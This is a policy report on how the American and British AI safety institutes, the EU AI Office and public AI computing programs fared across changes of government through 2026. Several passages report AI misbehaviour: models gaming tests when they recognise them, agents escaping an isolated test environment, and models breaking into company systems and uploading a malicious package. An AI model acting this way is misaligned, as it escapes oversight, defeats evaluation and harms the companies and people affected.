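Even a reassuring test result is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

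### Concern from 2023 to 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the best continuous record of American opinion. The table sets the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI beside what governments were doing:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | World leaders hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain |
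| 2024 | 51% | A second summit meets in Seoul |
| 2025 | 50% | The Paris summit emphasizes opportunity, and Britain drops "Safety" from its institute's name |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | India hosts an "AI Impact Summit" |

Public concern about AI rose sharply by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then hardly moved, but governments changed course in 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the 1970s, by contrast, the public stopped worrying about energy before Congress lost interest.

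In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. In July, a team of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told those models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

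Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their models. British government testers reported a separate case involving an Anthropic model, so some of this evidence came from public testing, but most came from the companies.

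Officials responded within weeks. In August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In October a federal task force commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety. But President Trump rejected AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown because it might help China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

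The incidents had less visible effect on public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans in September thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. A Fox News poll had found 59% in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but a five-point gap between different pollsters is weak evidence of a change.

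Public support for action on AI safety was already high. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

But few voters put AI first. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named technology in any month from January to July, and the share was still 1% in the next two readings. The share naming fuel prices rose from under 0.5% in February to 4% in May, then fell to 2% in July, so people still react quickly to what they pay for gasoline. After the November elections, a Republican pollster found that AI had driven 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely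 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters did turn against data centers, and opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

Breetz's account of crash programs helps explain why no president has proposed an $88 billion corporation for AI safety. Politicians compete to propose bigger plans when voters demand immediate action, and most voters worried about AI have not demanded it. The 2026 break-ins hurt companies that few voters deal with. An incident that closed hospitals or emptied bank accounts could make AI voters' top concern within weeks, and Congress would then probably choose among whatever plans were available.

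### Why prevention is hard to fund

Even a safety program that works faces a further problem, because voters cannot see the disasters it prevents. Suppose a testing institute costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It saves $1 billion a year on average, ten times its cost. But a president serving four years has about a 96% chance of avoiding the disaster with the institute and 92% without it, so the institute changes the outcome in only about four of every hundred presidential terms.

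Funding for pandemic preparedness rose after a crisis and then fell. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments more than $900 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 those grants had fallen to about $675 million, and a similar program for hospitals had fallen from about $515 million to $275 million. Some of the early money probably paid for one-time purchases, but inflation made the real cuts larger. Congress then spent trillions of dollars on Covid-19 and its economic effects. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not fund the plan.

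Voters give politicians little reason to behave differently. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

AI testing has one advantage over pandemic planning. Testers find specific faults, and an institute can show Congress a list of those that companies fixed before release. This advantage disappears if the findings stay secret, as many security findings must.

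### Which energy lessons apply

| Lesson from the energy programs | Testing institutes | A program like Hammond's |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a crisis shrinks when officials lose interest | Strongly | Strongly |
| An administration can weaken a program through vacancies and slow spending | Strongly | Strongly |
| Hasty targets make normal progress look like failure | Weakly | Strongly |
| Contractors and local politicians keep a bad project going | Weakly | Strongly |
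| A single expensive site leads to a yes-or-no vote | Not at all | Strongly |
| The product has to compete on price | Not at all | Not at all |

The differences come mostly from the data centers. An institute can cope with losing a third of its budget by running fewer tests, but a half-built secure data center is of little use. The chips in a data center also become outdated within a few years, so a delay like Clinch River's would leave the government with old hardware and a much higher bill for catching up with private companies. Renting computing power could avoid some of this, but the government would give up part of the physical security that Hammond wanted.

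### How the comparison could mislead

The best argument against the comparison is that the energy programs lost their purpose and AI safety work may not. Oil became cheap and uranium stayed plentiful, so Congress was right to stop much of what it had started. AI models are becoming more capable every few months, and the incidents of 2026 gave officials new reasons to test them. If that continues, the need for testing will grow, and the quick loss of support for synthetic fuels will be a poor guide to how long support for testing lasts.

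Energy may also be the wrong field to compare. A testing institute has more in common with a drug regulator or an air accident investigator than with a fuel plant, and governments have kept both for decades. But those bodies have legal powers over companies, and new drugs and crashes give them steady work. An institute that tests models only when companies agree lacks those powers and has no guarantee of work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) raises a similar objection to nuclear comparisons, arguing that they are misdirecting AI policy.

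Starting quickly might also matter more than lasting a long time. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* forecast that some form of government project to build AI as capable as humans would exist by 2027 or 2028. If the most dangerous period is only a few years away, a program that closes after six years could still serve its purpose. That is a reason to build on institutes that already have staff and access to models, since a new body can take years to start working, as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation did.

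## What happened to the American and British AI institutes when governments changed?

Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Both governments put their institutes inside existing ministries without legislation, and both lost power within fifteen months. By late 2026 the British institute had about eight times the annual budget of the American one, and its directors were advising the prime minister. The American institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Changes of government explain part of this gap, but much of it existed from the start.

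### How well the two institutes match

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| First money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | £100 million (about $120 million) |
| Power over companies | None | None |
| New party takes office | January 2025 | July 2024 |
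| New names | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | February 2025 |

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. When Sunak turned the taskforce into an institute, his government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute days after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress first appropriated money for it in March 2024, providing up to $10 million.

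The two institutes did similar work. Neither could compel a company to provide a model for testing, so both relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and late that year the two institutes jointly reported on tests of one model from each company.

The political changes were less alike. Labour, which won the British election in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, so it wanted more oversight than Sunak did. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order, so the American institute faced a new government that had campaigned against the policy it came from.

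### Two new names for the American institute

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

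Under its new mission, CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. It would concentrate on risks that testers could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate Chinese and other foreign models, and try to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The mission left out bias and discrimination, which NIST's AI work had covered under Biden.

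The administration kept giving CAISI work, including a long series of tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, sorted these tasks and the ones in Lutnick's announcement into four groups to estimate what they would cost. One group involved bringing experts on the most advanced AI into government. Another involved developing tests for questions such as whether a model gives someone real help in building a bioweapon. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier to misuse.

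In the autumn of 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It is still part of NIST. David Lewis's method of counting closed agencies would classify both the American and the British institutes as survivors, but it would miss most of what happened to them.

### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have spent far less on the center and still complied. But it seems to have spent about the full amount, since Gates and Szakal put the center's current funding at $11.0 million.

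Trump requested $28.0 million for CAISI for 2027, more than twice as much as before, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratories by 14%. Presidents who want to weaken a program usually start by requesting less, as Ronald Reagan did with solar research. NIST officials presented the increase as a way to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and secure the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for studying advanced Chinese models.

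By early December 2026 Congress had not acted on the request:

| Stage | Amount for CAISI | Amount for NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | Up to $10 million | $844 million for laboratories |
| Fiscal 2027, White House request | $28 million | $729 million for laboratories |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | No separate figure in NIST's summary | $725 million for laboratories |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate bill | No separate figure in the committee's summary | $1.1 billion for all of NIST |

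The Senate figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. It is hard to compare with the House bill, which gives NIST $1.3 billion including local projects requested by individual members, and about $1.0 billion without them. Either chamber could still direct NIST to spend $28 million on CAISI. Under the House bill, that would require NIST to cut its other laboratory work by about $135 million from the 2026 level, because total laboratory funding would fall by $118 million while CAISI's funding rose by $17 million.

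The stopgap funding that runs until December 11 should keep CAISI at about its 2026 level. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the 2027 amounts as unsettled.

Few of the people involved think $10 million is enough. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, estimated that it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). But Obernolte's own bill to put the center into law would authorize only $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

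### Three directors and no reports

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, reports that the government hired a new director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped so suddenly. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, had by then asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

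Some of the silence may be legitimate. A report explaining how a model can break into computer networks could help attackers, and the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures that same month. These concerns would justify omitting details or delaying certain reports, but they do not obviously justify publishing nothing. The halt also hurts the center politically, because its best argument for a bigger budget is a record of faults that it found and companies fixed, and Congress cannot consider that record without seeing it.

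Two former government officials then told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should run such institutions.

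The evidence for the arrangement is limited. Both officials had left government and spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The story gives no example of an altered finding. An informal arrangement is still risky, because no public rule sets out who may hold back a report or on what grounds. If the center declared an American company's model safe, outsiders could not tell whether its staff or the White House had made that judgment.

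### The case for being close to the president

Some people argue that the new arrangement could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money, by bringing it closer to Trump.

This argument has some force. Kratsios works for the president, and his support for more resources probably matters more to Republican appropriators than a letter from researchers would. Decisions about AI were moving to the White House anyway. In early October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Claire Carter (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. If that group decides what the government does about a dangerous model, testers who cannot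 reach it will have little influence.

But closeness has not yet brought the center money. The White House requested $28 million months before the reported change, so the center did not need the arrangement to get the president's backing. It still needs an appropriation, which only Congress can provide. Gerald Ford's proposed $100 billion energy authority also had a president's support, but it never reached the Senate floor.

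Closeness to the Trump administration also creates a risk for the center later. In 2025 the institute was vulnerable because Republicans associated it with Biden. If the public comes to see the center as part of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a Democratic president might treat it as Trump treated Biden's institute. Lewis's finding about unfriendly presidents does not directly cover agencies whose political identity changes later, because he looked only at which party was in power when an agency was founded, but the same motive would apply.

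The center's role under the new group is also unclear. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Trump asked leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and do what he called "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. A partial answer came in December 2026, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. If private auditors do most of the checking, the government will still need people who can judge the auditors. CAISI would be the natural place for them, but it would need far more than $10 million a year to do this well.

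### AISI under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Labour kept Sunak's institute when Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also added a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

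Britain's renaming of its institute resembles what Lutnick did four months later. Both governments dropped the word "safety," narrowed the mission toward national security, and wanted to sound friendlier to the AI industry after the Paris summit. The renaming therefore cannot explain why the institutes ended up so different, since Britain's dropped some subject matter but kept its senior staff and budget.

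The money continued under three prime ministers:

| Prime minister | Party | Main funding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Conservative | £100 million for the original taskforce in 2023, then a pledge of yearly funding to 2030 |
| Keir Starmer | Labour | £200 million at the 2025 Spending Review for AI testing and defenses |
| Andy Burnham | Labour | An extra £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget |

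The £200 million probably covered more than AISI, since *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists it together with a later £500 million for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million is for the institute alone.

The Treasury announced the £120 million on October 23, 2026, five days before the Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million, enough to fund CAISI for 16 years at its current $10 million a year. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had to stay ahead of threats "from cyberattacks to biological risks" while building more of the technology its security depends on.

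The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI was receiving about $80 million (£60 million) a year. The new £120 million will raise that by about two-thirds if the government spreads it over three years, or by 40% if it takes five.

Much of this growth followed a scare. The Budget came a few months after the testing incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Burnham told Parliament in November that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Congress increased energy spending after a similar scare in 1979 and lost interest within a few years. AISI's new funding could shrink the same way if the attacks stop making news.

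### The directors' letter

On November 29, 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn him about the pace of AI development. The government published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. By then Burnham had read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, a Labour member who took part, posted a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

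In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded, with a good deal of doubt, that unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and that serious harm could follow.

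Burnham responded the same day by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models independently. He made the same offer to other countries. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

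Burnham also called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it, whereas Trump has never spoken of Biden's institute this way. Praise from a Labour prime minister for a Conservative's creation makes it harder for either party to treat the British institute as the other side's project.

The letter shows that AISI's directors can reach the prime minister with a serious warning and that the government will publish it. But Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, and the warning supported his policy, so the letter does not show that the institute could publish findings a government dislikes. Testing the institute's independence would require a harder case, such as a report that a company the government was courting had released a dangerous model.

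### Doubts about AISI's role

Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as demands for regulation grew. The article, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, appeared that October in The House, a magazine about Parliament. Taylor credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI, but described it as "treading a delicate path".

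AISI needs companies' permission to test their models, so it has to stay on good terms with them. If the government gave it the power to fine companies or block releases, companies might voluntarily share less with it. But if it stays an adviser, it could find a serious fault and be unable to make the company fix it. Human rights groups want an AI law and an independent regulator with real powers. Labour promised in 2024 to make companies' testing commitments legally binding, but by November 2026 it had not passed a law to do so.

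Companies can also control what outsiders learn. Byrne told Burnham at the committee that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, such as details that could help attackers, but a government that depends on voluntary access cannot easily check which deletions were necessary. Burnham replied that some of the companies' leaders had told him governments needed to intervene. One of the four principles he proposed was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.

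### Why the gap widened

The simplest explanation is that AISI started with more money. Its founding £100 million was about twelve times Congress's first $10 million. The two sums covered different periods, but the gap was too large for that to matter much. Lewis found no clear link between an agency's starting budget and its survival, and both institutes have survived. But starting money may greatly affect how useful an institute becomes. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including pay, security and computing, CAISI's $10 million would support about 33 people and AISI's $80 million about 267.

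The funding gap kept growing because of decisions made after each change of government, not because of AISI's early advantage. Congress held the American budget at $10 million, while Labour first maintained AISI's funding and then increased it.

Party politics explains the changes of 2025 well, but it explains the American turmoil of 2026 much less well. Trump had promised to repeal the order behind the American institute, and Labour had wanted stricter oversight than the Conservatives. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, but only the American one also lost its director within weeks. In 2026, the director who lasted a few days and the replacement who resigned had both taken the job under Trump, who had also proposed expanding the center in his budget. The center was already his administration's institution, so hostility to Biden cannot account for the turmoil. Officials in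 the administration seem to have disagreed about what the center was for and who should run it.

AISI has also had an advocate close to the prime minister from the start. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the original taskforce, reported directly to Sunak. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI before becoming one of AISI's directors. In 2025 Starmer made Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, his AI adviser, and Leung kept the AISI job. A prime minister who closed the institute would therefore lose a source of advice on AI.

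CAISI may now have a similar sponsor through its informal reporting to the White House. But Britain's institute has published regularly under its arrangement, while CAISI had stopped publishing by the time its own began. A sponsor at the top of government protects an institute's funding much better than its independence, and the two can conflict.

AISI's freedom to hire has probably mattered a lot too. It offers technical staff salaries of up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, though still far below what AI companies offer. CAISI hires under federal rules, and Trump ordered a hiring freeze on his first day in office. The institute was barely a year old then, so most of its staff were recent hires and easy to dismiss. In June 2026, Obernolte proposed an amendment that would have let the center hire enough technical experts to do its work, but he withdrew it, according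 to a list from House Science Committee Republicans. He also withdrew an amendment to raise the center's authorization to $100 million a year. Because of pay rules, CAISI might struggle to hire the right people even if it received $28 million tomorrow.

Early results seem to have mattered less. AISI published its first test results in May 2024, two months before the election, and released its testing software for anyone to use. The American institute's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models came out after Trump had won. This is some evidence that publishing early helps, but Labour had already decided to support AI oversight. In 2025 CAISI also published findings on DeepSeek that suited an administration worried about China, but this did not prevent the vacancies that followed. Publishing seems to reflect an institute's health more than it improves it.

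Access to companies' models does not explain the gap either, because both institutes have relied on voluntary access to many of the same companies. The American institute should have had an easier time, since most of those companies are American. Company support may help explain why Trump kept CAISI at all. One competent testing office can spare companies dozens of separate requests from agencies that know less about AI.

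Budget procedure matters more than either of these. A British government with a majority controls both the ministry and the money, and the House of Commons almost never refuses its spending plans. The Treasury could announce £120 million for AISI and put it in the Budget within a week. Trump's request for CAISI went to Congress in the first half of 2026, and months later Congress still had not answered. A British institute can therefore grow much faster when the prime minister wants it to. It can also shrink faster, because it has no separate legislature to protect its funding, as Congress protected solar research from some of Reagan's cuts.

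Britain also has more reason to want such an institute. Apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, it has few companies developing the most advanced models, and testing gives its ministers information and influence that they could not easily get otherwise. American leaders can call the heads of the companies, and their spy agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories have their own specialists. Some American testing may have moved to those agencies and laboratories, where it is secret, so comparing CAISI with AISI may understate the American effort. But secret testing doesn't help the public, or a rival company looking for the same fault in its own model.

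The best explanation is that AISI started much larger and had a sponsor at the top of government, with a budget system that let the sponsor act quickly. With only two institutes to compare, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed. The British case is also a weaker test than it looks, because the institute has not yet faced a government that campaigned against its work. AISI has been through one change of party, to a party that favored its work, and one change of prime minister within that party. The next general election must take place by the summer of 2029.

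### The EU AI Office

The European Union took a different approach by giving its AI Office a law to enforce. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act, which is binding in every member state, took effect that August. The Act empowers the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, and the Commission carries out much of the work through the AI Office. The office is exposed to the same quiet weakening as CAISI, because a new Commission can cut its staff, appoint a timid director or be slow to open cases. But the Commission cannot abolish the duties the office enforces unless the European Parliament and the member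 states' governments publicly amend the Act.

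## Why are public computing programs for AI research easy to cut?

Public compute programs spend most of their money on machines, unlike testing institutes, which spend much of theirs on specialists. The machines need a building, a power supply and trained staff before researchers can use them, and they fall behind newer ones within a few years. Since 2023 the American and British governments have promised researchers far more computing power than they have delivered.

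### What the money buys

A safety researcher who wants to study how a model works internally has to run it on suitable chips. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Just to load the model, the researcher needs eight chips with 128 gigabytes each. Few university departments can spare that many for one project.

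Chips are only part of the cost. The University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, EPCC, is raising the power capacity of a computer room from 6 to 30 megawatts for a new national supercomputer. EPCC (2026) calculated that the computer's 24-megawatt share equals the average electricity use of about 14 Edinburgh Airports. Cooling and electrical equipment takes up around 70% of the building.

Researchers also need people to allocate computing time, write instructions and help them move their software to unfamiliar machines. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for this work separately, through an operations center for its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the resource connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with computing power, data or models in its first two and a half years.

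NAIRR's goals include AI interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust, but safety is a small part of its purpose. NSF's examples of its results range from agriculture and drug discovery to cybersecurity and education. A cut to NAIRR would therefore hurt safety researchers along with many others, and few members of Congress would see it as a cut to AI safety.

### The National AI Research Resource

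A federal task force proposed in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, including $750 million every two years on new computing resources. NSF launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024 under Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Fourteen federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organizations contributed computing time, data and software to the pilot.

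The pilot continued after Donald Trump revoked that order. His administration's fiscal 2026 budget request kept it, and the White House's AI Action Plan called for running NAIRR long term. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026.

For fiscal 2026, a House committee proposed $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025) and a Senate committee proposed $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). Congress settled on the Senate's figure, which MacKenzie welcomed in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* on behalf of a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. That was about 7% of the roughly $433 million a year that the task force's plan averaged.

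In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. That is $7 million a year for work that the task force expected to cost $55 million to $65 million. The award covers a national website, user support, training and coordination, while other agencies and companies supply most of the computers. NSF said the center marks a move from a pilot to "a sustained national capability", but its *Super Intelligence* web page still lists NAIRR as a pilot.

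Congress has not passed a law establishing NAIRR. The House version of the CREATE AI Act would do so, and it has 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors. House Science Committee Republicans reported that the committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The vote was on June 25, 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version in April. Jay Obernolte's draft of a broader AI law, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), also has a section on NAIRR.

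The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to the University of Washington, so the sponsors have a good chance to try again.

The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) would not guarantee much computing power even if it passed. It specifies no funding amount and relies on contributions from agencies, states and private organizations. NSF could charge some users fees, as long as it kept a free tier, and could spend the proceeds without a new appropriation. Those fees would be safe from a budget cut, but most eligible users are universities, nonprofits and government bodies, so the fees probably would not pay for many chips.

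NAIRR gives many research teams a small amount of support each. Its roughly 900 teams average about two per House district, and $30 million a year comes to about $33,000 per team. A chemist who loses access works more slowly but keeps their job, and voters don't notice. The new operations center will have employees who would lose more if the program were cut, but they work mainly in two cities.

NAIRR also depends on NSF's budget, which faces large cuts. In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request*, the White House asked for 55% less for the agency than in 2025 and 63% less for its computing directorate. The House committee proposed a smaller cut of 20% to the agency. The White House request would cut AI much less, to $655 million from the more than $700 million a year that NSF says it invests now. NAIRR may therefore be one of NSF's safer programs, even as the agency shrinks.

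NSF has already lost part of its computing budget because Congress labeled the money emergency spending. Such spending does not count toward normal limits, but the president has to agree that there is an emergency. Congress provided $234 million this way for NSF's large construction projects in fiscal 2025, and Trump decided there was no emergency and cancelled it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The same account pays for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large computing center led from Texas that NAIRR's users are supposed to share. The project survived because Congress gave the account $251 million for 2026 without needing his agreement, and the 2027 request includes $81 million for the facility.

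The government is willing to spend heavily on AI computers for its own laboratories. The 2027 budget request sought $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. That is 40 times NAIRR's 2026 funding. The laboratories have permanent staff, local members of Congress and work that the Energy Department wants done, while NAIRR's users are scattered and choose their own projects.

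### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and an AI Research Resource. In October it chose Edinburgh as the site for the supercomputer, which was due to start work in 2025. The AI Research Resource paid for new computers in Bristol and Cambridge, and the government promised AISI priority access to those computers. In November ministers pledged another £500 million for the AI Research Resource.

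The new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans on August 2, 2024:

| Commitment | Amount | Position in August 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, first money | £300 million | In the budget and distributed | Kept |
| AI Research Resource, extra money | £500 million | Announced | Cancelled |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million | Site chosen, part of the building paid for by the university | Cancelled, then up to £750 million in June 2025 |

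The new science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had allocated no money to it (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). His Conservative counterpart, Andrew Griffith, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend its budget that year (TechRadar, *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan*).

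Both men could be right. British departments get their budgets in spending reviews that cover a few years at a time, and the one in force in 2024 ended the following March, before most of the Edinburgh money would have been due. Spare money in one year could not pay for an £800 million project lasting several, but by Kyle's standard almost any long project is partly unfunded until the next spending review. Data Center Dynamics reported that the university, relying on the promise, had spent £31 million on a new wing for the computer.

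Announced funding is even easier to cancel than unobligated American money, because no contract or law backs it. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was then blaming the Conservatives for a £22 billion gap in the public finances, so the government could also present the cut as fixing a problem it had inherited. The computers in Bristol and Cambridge were much safer because abandoning them would have saved little.

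Reeves restored up to £750 million for Edinburgh ten months later, so she probably cancelled the project for reasons other than its merit. The university had lobbied for the money, and its site made the project easier to approve because it already had a 30-megavolt-ampere power supply, which would have taken time and money to build elsewhere.

The interruption still harmed users. EPCC began searching for a supplier at the end of July 2026, expects to announce a winner in early 2027 and plans to open the new service in early 2028. The research funding agency closed ARCHER2, the national supercomputer being replaced, in November 2026, more than a year before the new service is due to open. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called that decision inexplicable. After the cancellation, Coveney and Highfield (2024) had argued in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*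 that Britain needed a long-term plan that did not depend on politicians' changing preferences.

The AI Research Resource has recovered too. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) put the resource's size at £750 million in December 2026. The government had just agreed to buy chips for it from three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. These suppliers would fight a cut, much as corn growers defend the ethanol mandate. But researchers may find chips from new companies harder to use than the ones they already write software for.

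### How fast a public computer falls behind

A public computing cluster falls behind because AI companies keep buying bigger computers. If the computing power that leading developers use tripled every year while a public cluster stayed the same, the cluster's size relative to theirs would fall to a third of its original value after one year, a ninth after two and 1/27 after three.

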